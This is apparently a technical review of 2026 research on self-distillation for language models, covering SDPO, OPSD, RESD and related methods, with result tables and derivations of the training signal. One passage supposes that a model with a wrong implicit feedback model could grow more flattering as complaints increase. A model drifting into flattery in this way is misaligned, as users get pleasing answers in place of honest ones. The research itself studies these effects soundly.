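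The paper does not specify how the researchers scored the initial self-teacher. If they used only the tests from training, the teacher had an easier task than the student, and the real gain is larger than it looks. If they sampled the teacher's tokens more randomly, as in training, the real gain is smaller than it looks. In a second comparison, which is less open to this doubt, Hübotter and colleagues tracked the student and the self-teacher together on the questions in each training batch. The student again ended up well above the self-teacher's initial accuracy.

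This evidence suggests that a student can do better without feedback than the original model did with it. But the original model had only one round of feedback. The student attempted 32 questions per step, eight times each, so by step 60 it had attempted each question about 117 times on average. The original model might also have done better with that much feedback.

To test this on harder questions, the researchers selected 19 problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved and compared three ways of using up to 2,750 attempts on each. They sampled independent answers, kept adding feedback to the untrained model's prompt, or trained the model with SDPO on that single problem. On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, independent sampling in 41.5%, and feedback in the prompt in 35.6%. Training on the feedback therefore worked better than repeatedly showing it to the untrained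 model, though the prompt had room for only the most recent messages.

The initial self-teacher failed every attempt at 15 of these 19 problems. Evidently, a self-teacher can give useful guidance on a problem it can't solve. It only has to make a small improvement more likely, such as avoiding a crash, and the next attempt produces new feedback.

On eight of the 19 problems, independent sampling needed fewer attempts on average than SDPO. On the nine hardest, SDPO averaged 1,739 attempts and independent sampling 2,180, counting each failed run as 2,750. The paper's claim of a threefold speedup refers to the point at which each method had solved 22% of these cases.

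SDPO also improved performance on new questions. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B trained on some undergraduate chemistry questions and was tested on others. Its test score rose from 41.2% to 80.9%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. The paper gives no initial self-teacher score for the test questions, so the results don't show whether a student can outperform its initial self-teacher on questions it hasn't trained on.

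### Frozen and moving teachers

In SDPO the self-teacher can learn along with the student. Hübotter and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing four self-teachers on the programming questions. Each score is the best reached within 90 training steps.

| Self-teacher | Student's best score |
|---|---|
| Always identical to the current student, apart from the feedback | 36.1% |
| Frozen at its initial weights | 48.8% |
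| Weights that move 1% of the way to the student's at each update | 49.3% |
| Initial and current predictions combined, with 1% weight on the current ones | 50.6% |

A self-teacher that copied every change in the student performed worst, and training eventually broke down. Errors in the student immediately became errors in the teacher, and nothing stabilized either one. The two teachers that changed slowly did better than the frozen one by 0.5 and 1.8 points. With standard errors of up to 0.9 points, this is modest evidence that an improving teacher helps, and the best result came from a teacher that gave the current model only 1% of the weight.

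Most of the gain therefore doesn't require the teacher's weights to improve. The student with a frozen teacher reached 48.8%, about six points above the 42.5% the initial self-teacher achieved with the same kinds of feedback. This is possible because the frozen teacher keeps receiving new attempts and new feedback. At first it may only help the student avoid a crash. Once the program runs, the feedback shows a wrong result, and the same teacher can help fix that. A teacher that can make each repair separately may lead the student to a program the teacher could not have written after one message. In the earlier experiments with planted faults, models were fairly good at such local repairs.

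### When repeated readings help

Repetition can also help when the model sometimes misunderstands a message. Suppose a model interprets a certain kind of correction properly 70% of the time, and each interpretation is independent. The majority of 25 interpretations will be right about 98% of the time. But if the model always misreads the same 30% of corrections, its accuracy will stay at 70% no matter how many times it interprets them.

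Real errors probably lie between these cases. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of corrections and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 70%. A majority of 25 would be right on nearly all the easier corrections but on less than 2% of the harder ones, for a total of about 80%. Overall accuracy would improve, but the model would almost always misread the harder corrections.

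If the self-teacher favours the right reading of the feedback 70% of the time, an SDPO student that matched the average of its predictions would still follow the wrong reading 30% of the time, rather than always following the majority. The student follows the more common reading more often when it favours its most probable tokens. Hübotter and colleagues tested their students at a temperature of 0.6, which turns a 70–30 split between two tokens into roughly 80–20. A teacher that is updated during training could strengthen the common reading further, because each round starts from the result of the last.

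Programming suits averaging better than most conversations do, because different attempts fail in different ways and the model sees different messages about the same underlying mistake. A model repeatedly told "Be kinder" sees the same message each time.

### Models that are too weak to teach themselves

SDPO helped larger models more. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, it was only slightly better than GRPO at the small end and much better at the large end. In the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO beat GRPO with 7 billion weights but did worse with 1.5 billion. One would expect this if small models are poor at using feedback in their prompts, though the researchers did not measure that ability separately at each size.

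They also combined the two methods, giving GRPO's signal 90% of the weight. The combination worked better than SDPO alone on the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly worse on the largest. An outside score seems to be most useful when the model's own interpretation is unreliable.

SDPO's results depend on more than the model's size. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 4,000 maths problems and tested it on eight sets of maths, science and general questions. SDPO averaged 38.8% and GRPO 39.6%, with SDPO slightly behind on all eight sets. The base model had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, which might make it worse at using feedback. The paper's own method averaged 46.3%. It gives the model feedback when all its attempts at a problem fail, but updates the weights only after an answer checker confirms that a new attempt has succeeded.

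### Learning from users' replies

In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues applied SDPO to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as the feedback. They trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a collection of real exchanges in which users complained, asked for changes or otherwise reacted to an answer. Older OpenAI models had written the answers, so the four models learned from feedback on other models' answers rather than their own.

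For Qwen3-8B, the researchers repeated the training with randomly chosen conversations, many of which contained no useful feedback.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (difficult maths and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
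| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small but consistent for the conversations with feedback. They did not come from copying the answers in the data, since ordinary fine-tuning on those answers lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Irrelevant replies also had little effect. If a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the log-ratios for the email stayed close to zero.

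With SDPO, Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and code, and two Olmo models improved only a little. These mixed results led the researchers to remark that gains depend on how reliably the base model interprets replies. This is plausible, but they did not test interpretation separately. Qwen3-4B also had the largest gain on AlpacaEval, which does not fit a simple rule that models gain more when they interpret replies better.

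A further experiment tested whether a model could adapt to one person. Qwen3-8B simulated a user with a fixed preference, such as for short, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B learned from the simulated user's replies. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and over 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user's preference switched to the opposite after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preference.

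For some tastes, the trained model did better than the original model did with a full description of the taste in its prompt, another case of a student exceeding what the original model could do with the relevant information. But Qwen3-8B was also the judge, and its judgments may have favored summaries that took a taste further than a real person would want. Stephan and colleagues' calculation showed that training can strengthen a preference beyond its level in the prompt, whether or not that is desirable.

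Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were too unreliable to play users who disliked filler praise and flattery, or to judge the results, so the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Qwen3-8B could still learn from the replies Claude wrote. Responding to a complaint about flattery was apparently easier for it than making such complaints in the right places.

### What the log-ratio measures

A short derivation shows where the training signal gets its content. Suppose the model's predictions with and without feedback are coherent, meaning that they all follow from one joint distribution P over answers and feedback. That distribution can be factored in two ways:

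P(y, f | x) = π(y | x) × p(f | x, y) = p(f | x) × π(y | x, f)

Dividing by π(y | x) × p(f | x) and taking logarithms gives

log [π(y | x, f) / π(y | x)] = log [p(f | x, y) / p(f | x)]

The left side is SDPO's log-ratio for a whole answer. The right side compares how probable the feedback is given this answer with how probable it is overall. The term p(f | x, y) is a feedback model that is implicit in the model's own predictions and has not been estimated from people's behaviour. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, prove the same identity for each token and show that the tokens' log-ratios add up to the whole answer's.

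In the earlier example, the student writes the version of the range function with "+ 1" 80% of the time, and the self-teacher writes it 10% of the time. If the two versions are the only possible answers, these figures would follow from the model implicitly giving the message "Don't include n" a probability of 0.5% with the "+ 1" version and 18% with the other. The message's overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 18% = 4%, and the log-ratios are ln(0.5/4) ≈ −2.08 and ln(18/4) ≈ +1.50, as before. If the model took the message to be about the variable's name, it might give the message the same probability with both versions. The log-ratios would then be zero, and training would not correct the mistake.

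In a real conversation, "Don't include n" is most likely to follow an answer that includes n. If a model used the message only as a clue to what the answer had been, it would assign the mistaken answer a higher probability, and training would reinforce the mistake. SDPO's prompt avoids this by putting the message before the answer and asking for a correct solution. The implicit feedback model therefore concerns which answer is appropriate given the message, not which answer led to it.

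If the self-teacher has older weights than the student, the log-ratio contains a second term. Shen and colleagues show that this term compares the two models' predictions without feedback. It pulls the student back towards the older weights regardless of the feedback.

### Does the signal follow what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to argue that SDPO pursues the user's wishes. Their Proposition 3.1 makes two main assumptions. One is that the model updates coherently on the reply. The other is that users are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they are more likely to send a message the more they stand to gain from it:

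p(f | x, y) ∝ p(f | x) × exp(r(x, y, f))

Here r is the user's hidden reward. The log-ratio, averaged over the replies that an answer y would receive, then equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r(x, y) is the average reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The researchers conclude that SDPO can be seen as implicitly maximising the hidden reward, but they call the assumptions idealised.

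Z depends on the answer, so one can't ignore it when comparing answers. Under the proposition's assumptions, the average log-ratio also equals the KL divergence between the replies to this answer and replies in general. This divergence is large for any answer that draws unusual replies, including angry ones. Suppose 90% of all replies are thanks and 10% are complaints. A good answer that gets thanks 99% of the time has an average log-ratio of about 0.07, while a bad one that gets complaints 90% of the time has an average of about 1.76, so maximising the average log-ratio would favour the bad answer.

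In practice, the prompt asks the model to use the reply as a guide, which changes what the model does with a complaint. The proposition leaves this out, so the experiments are better evidence than the proposition for the claim that SDPO makes models more helpful.

### Only unexpected feedback teaches a coherent model

The identity also determines when there is something to learn. Suppose feedback arrives exactly as often as a coherent model implicitly expects. Averaging the self-teacher's predictions over all possible feedback gives

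Σ_f p(f | x) × π(y | x, f) = Σ_f P(y, f | x) = π(y | x)

The self-teacher's predictions, averaged over the feedback the model predicts, equal the student's. In the range example, the student gives the "+ 1" version a probability of 80% and the message "Don't include n" a probability of 4%. The message lowers the probability of the "+ 1" version to 10%, while the absence of a message raises it slightly, to 82.9%. The average is 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 82.9% ≈ 80%.

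If people actually send the message 30% of the time, the average falls to about 61%, and the student has something to learn. Fresh feedback can therefore improve even a perfectly coherent model, as long as the feedback differs from what the model expected. (SDPO's loss favours a geometric average over the ordinary one. With the expected feedback it would move the student from 80% to about 80.7%, so a small drift remains even when there is nothing to learn.)

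How a model's predictions change in response to a message depends on the model, even though people determine how often the message arrives. If a model implicitly assigns "Be kinder" a higher probability with flattering answers than with gentle and honest ones, more complaints will produce more flattery, as with the wrong feedback models in the early theory.

### Real models are only roughly coherent

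The condition that the average self-teacher should equal the student is a version of the martingale property. A coherent learner's current prediction must equal the average of its future predictions, weighted by how likely it considers the data that would lead to each. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property in language models and found violations in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) points out that the tasks were artificial and used simple statistical distributions, so the results may be a poor guide to how models handle written corrections.

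Larger models may come closer to following Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) compared models from five families before any instruction training. When given evidence, the larger and more capable models changed their probabilities more consistently with the rule.

Shen and colleagues checked coherence in self-distillation on 100 four-option materials science questions. For each question, they gave the self-teacher each option in turn as the correct answer. They then tested whether the student's probabilities were a weighted average of the four resulting sets of predictions, as coherence requires. This held for all 100 questions with Qwen3-8B and for 80 with OLMo-3-7B.

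However, the test is easy to pass. A self-teacher given B as the answer assigns nearly all its probability to B, and does the same for the other options. Almost any set of student probabilities is a weighted average of four such predictions. The result doesn't show that models are coherent about feedback they have to interpret, so the identity is best treated as an approximation. Studies from May 2026 onwards examined in more detail what else the signal contains.

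Even if the implicit feedback model were coherent, it could still be wrong about what people mean. One way to improve it is to train it. The February paper on revised answers, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, includes a second method in which the model also learns to predict what the critic will write about its answers. This method checks the model's predictions against real comments, which SDPO never does.

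This method raised accuracy on Knights and Knaves to 88.0%, compared with 80.2% for training on revised answers. It was slightly better on one of the two maths tests, about equal on the other, and worse on creative writing. The trained model could critique and revise its own answers without the critic, although the improvement levelled off after a few rounds. Because the model is trained to reproduce whatever the critic writes, it also learns the critic's mistakes.

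## Why a better-informed self-teacher can still teach badly: findings from May to October 2026

In SDPO, the self-teacher scores the student's attempt without writing anything of its own, so it cannot compare the feedback with the attempt step by step before making its predictions. Several research groups found in 2026 that good feedback can have little effect for this reason. They also found that a self-teacher can use the feedback perfectly and still have nothing to teach the student.

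### Failure messages without a success to copy

The self-teacher in SDPO often has both a message about the failed attempt and a successful attempt at the same question. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* separates their effects by reducing the number of attempts per question from eight to one. With no other attempt to draw on, the self-teacher must rely on the message. In this setting, SDPO did much worse at tagging financial terms in company filings.

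The researchers' remedy, RESD, makes the model put its interpretation into words. After a failed attempt, the same model writes a diagnosis of what probably went wrong and how to avoid it. It also keeps a list of general lessons, and when it examines a new attempt, it marks the existing lessons as helpful, harmful or neutral. Software deletes any lesson marked harmful at least as often as helpful. The self-teacher's prompt then contains the original message, the diagnosis, the lessons, and a successful earlier attempt if there is one.

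The researchers tested RESD on tasks that the models could rarely do at first. In one, the model writes a program in a small special-purpose language that checks a tape of coloured symbols for a pattern. In another, it writes Python code that simulates bouncing objects. The figures are the share of new problems that the models solved completely.

| Task | Before training | SDPO | SDPO, also trained on its successes | RESD |
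|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape programs | 0.38% | 0.95% | 0.57% | 35.80% |
| Bouncing objects, easy | 0.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 4.25% |
| Bouncing objects, medium | 1.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% | 7.25% |
| Financial terms | 39.28% | 40.93% | 50.25% | 53.66% |

One tape problem shows how the diagnoses work. The program had to accept any tape containing the sequence BRBR. The first attempt failed to run because it referred to a state it had never defined. The second ran and passed 84% of the test cases, but it rejected tapes that began with a colour outside the pattern, a fault the model's diagnosis identified. The third skipped such colours and passed 96%, but it could loop forever once the tape was empty. The fourth was correct, though by then the prompt also contained a successful program from an earlier attempt.

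The diagnosis contributed most to RESD's gain on the tape programs, but the list of lessons and the stored successes also helped. RESD passed 77.0% of individual test cases, compared with 37.7% for SDPO. Its score fell to 51.4% without the diagnoses, 60.7% without the list of lessons and 60.2% without the stored successes. RESD's accuracy on the easy bouncing task declined after about 60 training steps, and the researchers suggest switching to GRPO once a model succeeds often enough to learn from rewards.

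The model being trained wrote all the diagnoses itself. It could therefore make better use of an error message by writing about it than it did when the message was only in its prompt.

### A reference solution that hardly matters at the error

Researchers can study this problem more closely in mathematical reasoning because they can mark where an attempt goes wrong. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a method closely related to SDPO, gives the self-teacher a reference solution. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the self-teacher's predictions differ most from the student's where the student made a mistake, as one would expect.

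They collected wrong attempts at Knights and Knaves puzzles and at maths problems of two difficulty levels. One model marked the sentences where the reasoning went wrong, and the researchers kept only the marks that two judge models accepted. They then examined the 20 tokens after the first marked sentence and compared them with up to 12 stretches of the same length after error-free sentences earlier in the same attempt. Their "error-span Z" is

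Z = (s_error − m_clean) / d_clean

Here s_error is the average signal after the error, and m_clean and d_clean are the mean and standard deviation of the same signal over the error-free stretches. Suppose the signal is the log-ratio of the tokens the student wrote. If it averages −0.02 in the error-free stretches, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and −0.07 after the error, then Z is −1. This means the self-teacher has become less likely to continue as the student did, by one standard deviation of the signal.

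Maniparambil and colleagues calculated Z for two signals, the KL divergence and the log-ratio. The KL divergence measures how much the reference changes the self-teacher's predictions, so its Z should be positive if the predictions change more after an error than elsewhere. The log-ratio measures whether the student's tokens became less probable, so its Z should be negative. To exclude changes that any solution would cause, the researchers subtracted the effect of a solution to a different problem. They also subtracted the score they got when they treated an error-free sentence as the error. A result of zero therefore means that the self-teacher does not react specifically to errors.

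These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, scoring its own attempts.

| Text in the self-teacher's prompt | Signal | Logic puzzles | Maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Size of change | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Reference solution | Student's tokens | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | Size of change | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
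| Critique by GPT-5.2 | Student's tokens | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | Size of change | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | Student's tokens | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

When the student made an error, the self-teacher with the reference solution hardly lowered the probability of the student's continuation, and on the harder maths problems it slightly raised it. A larger self-teacher, Qwen3-8B, did no better with the reference. With critiques that GPT-5.2 wrote after being given the same reference solution, the probability clearly fell on all three sets.

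A critique also changed the self-teacher's preferred next token. On the logic puzzles, among the tokens where the critique changed its predictions most, that preferred token became a word such as "Wait" or "But" in 23.9% of cases after an error and 7.7% elsewhere. With the reference solution in place of a critique, the figure was 4.9% both after an error and elsewhere. Training on critiques could therefore teach the student to stop and reconsider.

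The paper calls the reference signal "empty", which is a little too strong. In one exception, Olmo-3-32B-Think was clearly less likely to continue after errors in logic puzzles when it had the reference solution. The measure is also poorly suited to detecting help spread over a whole attempt. Maniparambil and colleagues found that the signal, averaged over an attempt, did not reliably distinguish right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem, but they tested only 28 to 49 problems per set, too few to rule out a modest effect.

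### Asking the same model for a critique

The researchers gave each critic the problem, the attempt and the reference solution, told it that the final answer was wrong, and asked it to list up to five errors. For each error, the critic gave a short quotation from the attempt and a reason. The researchers counted the critic as having located an error in the attempt if at least one quotation fell within five sentences of an agreed error.

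GPT-5.2 located an error in 57% of the wrong attempts at the logic puzzles, 62% at the maths problems and 67% at the harder maths problems. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 20%, 18% and 21% of its own wrong attempts. Luck may explain a good part of these lower figures. An attempt had about 500 sentences, so five quotations chosen at random would come close enough to a given error about 11% of the time, and more often if the attempt contained several errors. Still, on the maths problems, the self-written critiques contained some real information about where the mistakes were. They made the self-teacher react more to errors than to the rest of the attempt, and the difference was statistically significant on at least the easier set.

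One of the puzzles shows how a model can be given the right answer without working out what it implies. Every islander is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. An islander called Liam denies that Yara is a knave if and only if she is a knight. The claim he denies is always false, so his denial is true and he must be a knight. Qwen3-1.7B overlooked the negation and concluded that he was a knave. GPT-5.2 pointed out this mistake. In its own critique, Qwen3-1.7B repeated the faulty argument, called it correct, and then copied the reference answer, in which Liam is a knight.

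When Maniparambil and colleagues removed the quotations from GPT-5.2's critiques, the self-teacher's reaction was less specific to the error. When they removed the reasons, the self-teacher still reacted at the error but did much less to discourage the student's continuation. Tyen and colleagues had found that a model could often repair an error when given only its location, but in their experiment the model wrote a new step. A self-teacher that only scores an old attempt seems to need the reason as well.

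### Critiques that follow the student's steps

Kara and Ersoy found another reason why a correct reference solution can be a poor guide. Two correct solutions to a maths problem may differ in notation, order of steps or phrasing. A self-teacher given one solution assigns higher probabilities to text that resembles it, and therefore lower probabilities to the student's wording throughout, even where the student's reasoning is correct.

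The student, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained with a frozen self-teacher. The experiment compared the reference solution with critiques by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with about 19 times as many weights. The critic also read the reference solution. It had to copy the student's correct steps word for word, replace the first wrong step with a correct one in the student's style, and finish the solution from there.

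| Training signal | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Critique aligned with the student's steps | 35.83% | 56.67% |

The test had only 30 problems, with 12 answers to each, so the difference of 13.34 points between the last two majority votes comes from four problems. Kara and Ersoy also report the best result from any stage of training, chosen on those same 30 problems, which somewhat inflates all the figures. The comparison does control for access to a full solution, since both self-teachers had one in their prompts, but the aligned critique presented it in a more useful form.

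Small changes to the critique could reverse its effect. When the critic confirmed that a solution was correct without repeating it, the self-teacher still lowered the probabilities of the student's correct tokens. When the critic quoted the whole wrong step before correcting it, the self-teacher favoured the wrong step. Kara and Ersoy suspect induction heads, a copying mechanism that makes a language model more likely to continue a repeated passage the same way as before. They did not test this directly, but it would also fit the earlier SDPO result that a self-teacher with the failed attempt in its prompt tends to reproduce that attempt.

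Maniparambil and colleagues' critiques also quoted the student's mistakes, but usually still worked. The quotations were at most ten words long and came with a reason, which may have limited the copying. In a further test on solutions where people had marked the errors, the critiques did not discourage one model's wrong steps until the researchers left out the tokens that the critiques had quoted.

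If copying is the cause, some of the success of aligned critiques is weak evidence of understanding. A self-teacher can raise the probability of a step because the same words are in its prompt, whether the step is correct or wrong.

### Base 9 read as base 10

Sometimes the model reads the feedback but interprets it according to an old habit. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* with arithmetic in base 9, where nine is written as "10". The problems were given without stating that the base had changed. For example, (153 − 140) + (−3 − (−2 − (−8))) equals 4 in ordinary arithmetic but 3 in base 9, because −3 − 6 is written −10. Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.4% of such problems in ordinary arithmetic and 13.5% in base 9.

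The researchers gave the self-teacher either a full worked solution in base 9 or only the final answer. The self-teacher then wrote its own solution, and the student learned to predict that solution without the extra help. This differs from SDPO, where the student writes the attempts. To see which base a model was using, the researchers collected calculations that were correct in only one of the two bases, such as 12 − 4 = 7 (base 9) and 12 − 4 = 8 (base 10).

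Before training, the self-teacher did only 18% of these calculations in base 9, even with a full base-9 solution to the same problem in its prompt. With only the final answer in its prompt, it did none of them in base 9. The shares that the students did in base 9 after training are below.

| Self-teacher | Trained with full solutions | Trained with final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at its initial weights | 7% | 0% |
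| Moves 2% of the way to the student at each step | 20% | 1% |
| Moves 5% | 89% | 0% |
| Moves 10% | 97% | 3% |
| Moves 25% | 100% | 3% |

A frozen self-teacher interprets solutions the same way throughout training, while a moving one takes on some of what the student has learned. If the student has become slightly more likely to calculate in base 9, so has the moving self-teacher, which then makes better use of the next base-9 solution. With an update rate of 5%, the student ended up using base 9 far more consistently than the initial self-teacher had when shown the solution. The student's accuracy rose by about 51 points, compared with about 13 under a frozen self-teacher.

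This is good evidence that training can take a model beyond its initial interpretation of the material. But the improvement needed a starting point. With full solutions, the self-teacher already followed the new convention in 18% of the calculations, and the loop could build on those. With only final answers, it had nothing to build on at any speed. An answer of 3 where ordinary arithmetic gives 4 is a clue to the base, but the model had to work out the base itself, and it kept calculating in base 10.

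The same loop can amplify errors. In a comparison that used the same number of training steps on every task, the fastest-updating self-teacher left accuracy at or below its starting level. A student can do 100% of the counted calculations in base 9 and still give many wrong answers, because calculations that are wrong in both bases aren't counted. A frozen self-teacher was already close to the best on chemistry questions, where the material did not contradict an old habit.

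The gain also depended on who wrote the attempts. A second task rotated the compass by 90 degrees, so that moving north meant moving east. With the best-moving self-teacher in each case, Qwen2.5-7B gained 88 points when the self-teacher wrote the attempts, but only 26 when the student wrote them and the self-teacher scored them. The student's attempts stayed close to the old convention, so the self-teacher had few chances to demonstrate the new one.

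Simple imitation doesn't require a model to interpret the solutions it is trained on, because training makes their text more probable either way. Ordinary fine-tuning on the base-9 solutions raised accuracy by 59 points, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score on general tests by 7.9 points, compared with a drop of 2.8 points for the best self-distilled model.

A newer model, Gemma-4-12B, had the same difficulty. As a self-teacher, it often rejected the reference solution's arithmetic and frequently repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Zuin and colleagues had to add that the reference was correct "even where it looks unusual". Nobody had told the model about base 9, so −3 − 6 = −10 looked like a mistake. When feedback contradicts a model's assumptions, the model may treat the feedback as wrong.

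### An advantage the student cannot share

Even a self-teacher that interprets every correction properly may be unable to train the student to match it. Suppose half of all users who ask for the numbers from 1 to n want n included, half do not, and nothing in their requests shows which. A user's correction is privileged information, meaning text that only the self-teacher receives. With the correction in its prompt, the self-teacher assigns 90% probability to the version that user wants. The student receives only the request, so the best it can do is assign 50% to each version.

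Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, describe this limit mathematically. Let z be everything the student can see, R the privileged information, and q(a | z, R) the self-teacher's probability for the next token a. If training minimises the average divergence KL(q ‖ p), the best possible student is

p*(a | z) = E[q(a | z, R)]

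The right side is the self-teacher's prediction averaged over all the privileged information that could accompany z. The loss that remains is the conditional mutual information I(A; R | Z), which measures how much the self-teacher's choice of token depends on information the student lacks. In the example with the range, it is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Further training on the same kind of requests can't reduce this loss. The average can also make the student less certain than the self-teacher ever was, as it does here.

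The formula applies directly to users' preferences, which can differ for the same request, but less directly to maths. If every problem comes with one fixed solution, R does not vary once the problem is known, so the formula gives a loss of zero. A sufficiently capable student could work out the solution or memorise it. But in practice, the student may be unable to work out what the self-teacher can read.

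Hossain and colleagues measured this practical gap by cutting off Qwen3-1.7B's attempts at various points and letting the model finish them. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 37% of the time without help, 61% with only the final answer, and 77% with the reference solution. When the original attempt had succeeded, the rates were 95% without help and 99% with the reference solution. The self-teacher's advantage was therefore almost entirely on failed attempts, and much of it came from knowing the final answer.

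These results also help explain why the reference solution had so little effect on the predictions that Maniparambil and colleagues studied. The small model could often use a reference to finish a solution when it could write freely, but it had no chance to write when it was scoring the student's tokens.

### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) proved in *PAST* that a self-teacher can succeed every time and still leave the student unchanged. Their self-teacher sees the student's complete attempt, including the tokens after the one it is scoring.

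A simple game shows how this can happen. The student has to write T letters, each either A or B, and succeeds if they are all the same. At first, it chooses each letter at random. The chance of all As is (1/2)^T, and so is the chance of all Bs, which makes its success rate

2 × (1/2)^T = 2^(1−T)

For T = 10, this is 1/512, or about 0.2%.

The self-teacher looks at the last letter of the student's attempt and chooses that letter at every position. If the attempt ends in B, the self-teacher writes ten Bs, so it always succeeds. But before each letter the student writes, including the last, the attempt is still equally likely to end in A or B. Averaged over many attempts, the self-teacher therefore recommends A and B equally often at every position, which is what the student already does. Training changes nothing, and the success rate stays at 0.2%.

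The loss overstates how much there is to learn. The self-teacher is certain at each position while the student is evenly divided, so the divergence KL(q ‖ p) is ln 2 per letter, or about 6.9 for the whole attempt. A student that doesn't know the last letter in advance can't remove any of it.

The game would be easy to learn, since a student that always wrote A would win every time. A right-or-wrong reward could lead the student to that strategy by making it more likely to repeat its earlier letters, though slowly, with one success in 512 attempts. The self-teacher's method works only with information that becomes available after an attempt.

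Feng and colleagues also worked out when a self-teacher's advantage carries over to the student. At each point, the self-teacher's average recommendation has to favour tokens after which the student is more likely to succeed on its own. Their method therefore trains the self-teacher too. After a failed attempt, it rewards the self-teacher for finding a correct solution and penalises it for straying far from what the student would write. After a successful attempt, it trains the self-teacher to match the student. On three maths competitions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.4% with this method, 42.8% with ordinary OPSD and 38.6% before training. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over OPSD is 2.6 to 8.3 points.

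Hossain and colleagues took the simpler approach of training only on attempts that reached the right answer. Ordinary OPSD helped larger Qwen3 models less, improving them by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion weights, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion. The new method gained between 3.2 and 3.8 points at every size. But it needed many more attempts, generating 512 per step (eight for each of 64 problems), while OPSD generated 32 (one for each of 32 problems).

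This approach can't learn from the problems where feedback is most needed. The initial success rate on RESD's tape programs was 0.38%, so if all the problems were equally hard, eight attempts would include a success for only about 3% of them. RESD could still learn from the rest because the model also got information about its failures from error messages and diagnoses.

### What remains after averaging

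Averaging cancels only the recommendations that change with the privileged information. A self-teacher with a reference solution in its prompt may tend to write "according to the given solution", whatever the solution contains. A student trained on its predictions could then start to mention a given solution when it has none. Kara and Ersoy instructed the self-teacher not to refer to the solution or critique, which should reduce this risk.

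The prompt can also influence the self-teacher in much less obvious ways than through such a phrase. Hossain and colleagues broke down the difference between the self-teacher's predictions and those of the student, Qwen3-1.7B. The template that switches on the model's thinking mode accounted for 55.0% of the difference. The space for a reference solution and the instructions with it accounted for another 15.4%, and the solution's content for the remaining 29.6%. In a model with 4 billion weights, the content accounted for only 17.3%.

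On successful attempts, the self-teacher made similar predictions whether its prompt contained a correct solution, an unrelated solution, or no solution. Hossain and colleagues' method usually gives the self-teacher one of the student's failed attempts, and the student still improves. Improvement after self-distillation is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood the feedback, since it may have learned a more useful way of working that any similar prompt would have produced.

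### More computation or a better critic

Maniparambil and colleagues ran a small training experiment that helps separate the gains from a model examining its own work from the gains from a better critic. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 Knights and Knaves puzzles with four to eight people and tested it on larger ones. GRPO scored 50.9%, and a method combining rewards with a self-teacher given the reference solution scored 56.7%. Adding the model's own critiques to the second method raised its score to 59.3%, while adding critiques by GPT-5 mini instead raised it to 60.6%.

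The model's own critiques thus provided two-thirds of the extra gain and took up only 6% of the training time. They gave the self-teacher no new information, because it already had the reference solution used to write them. They helped because the model compared that solution with its attempt before scoring the tokens. RESD's diagnoses applied the same principle to error messages. Both results suggest that a model can understand more of its feedback than its immediate predictions reflect.

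The experiment also limits what one can conclude from the error-span measure. With GRPO, GPT-5 mini's critiques alone added 5.5 points, while the reference-based self-teacher added 5.8. Since the two gains were similar, the reference solution probably provided some useful signal. Some of its benefit may come from a general shift in how the student works, which a measure of individual errors would miss.

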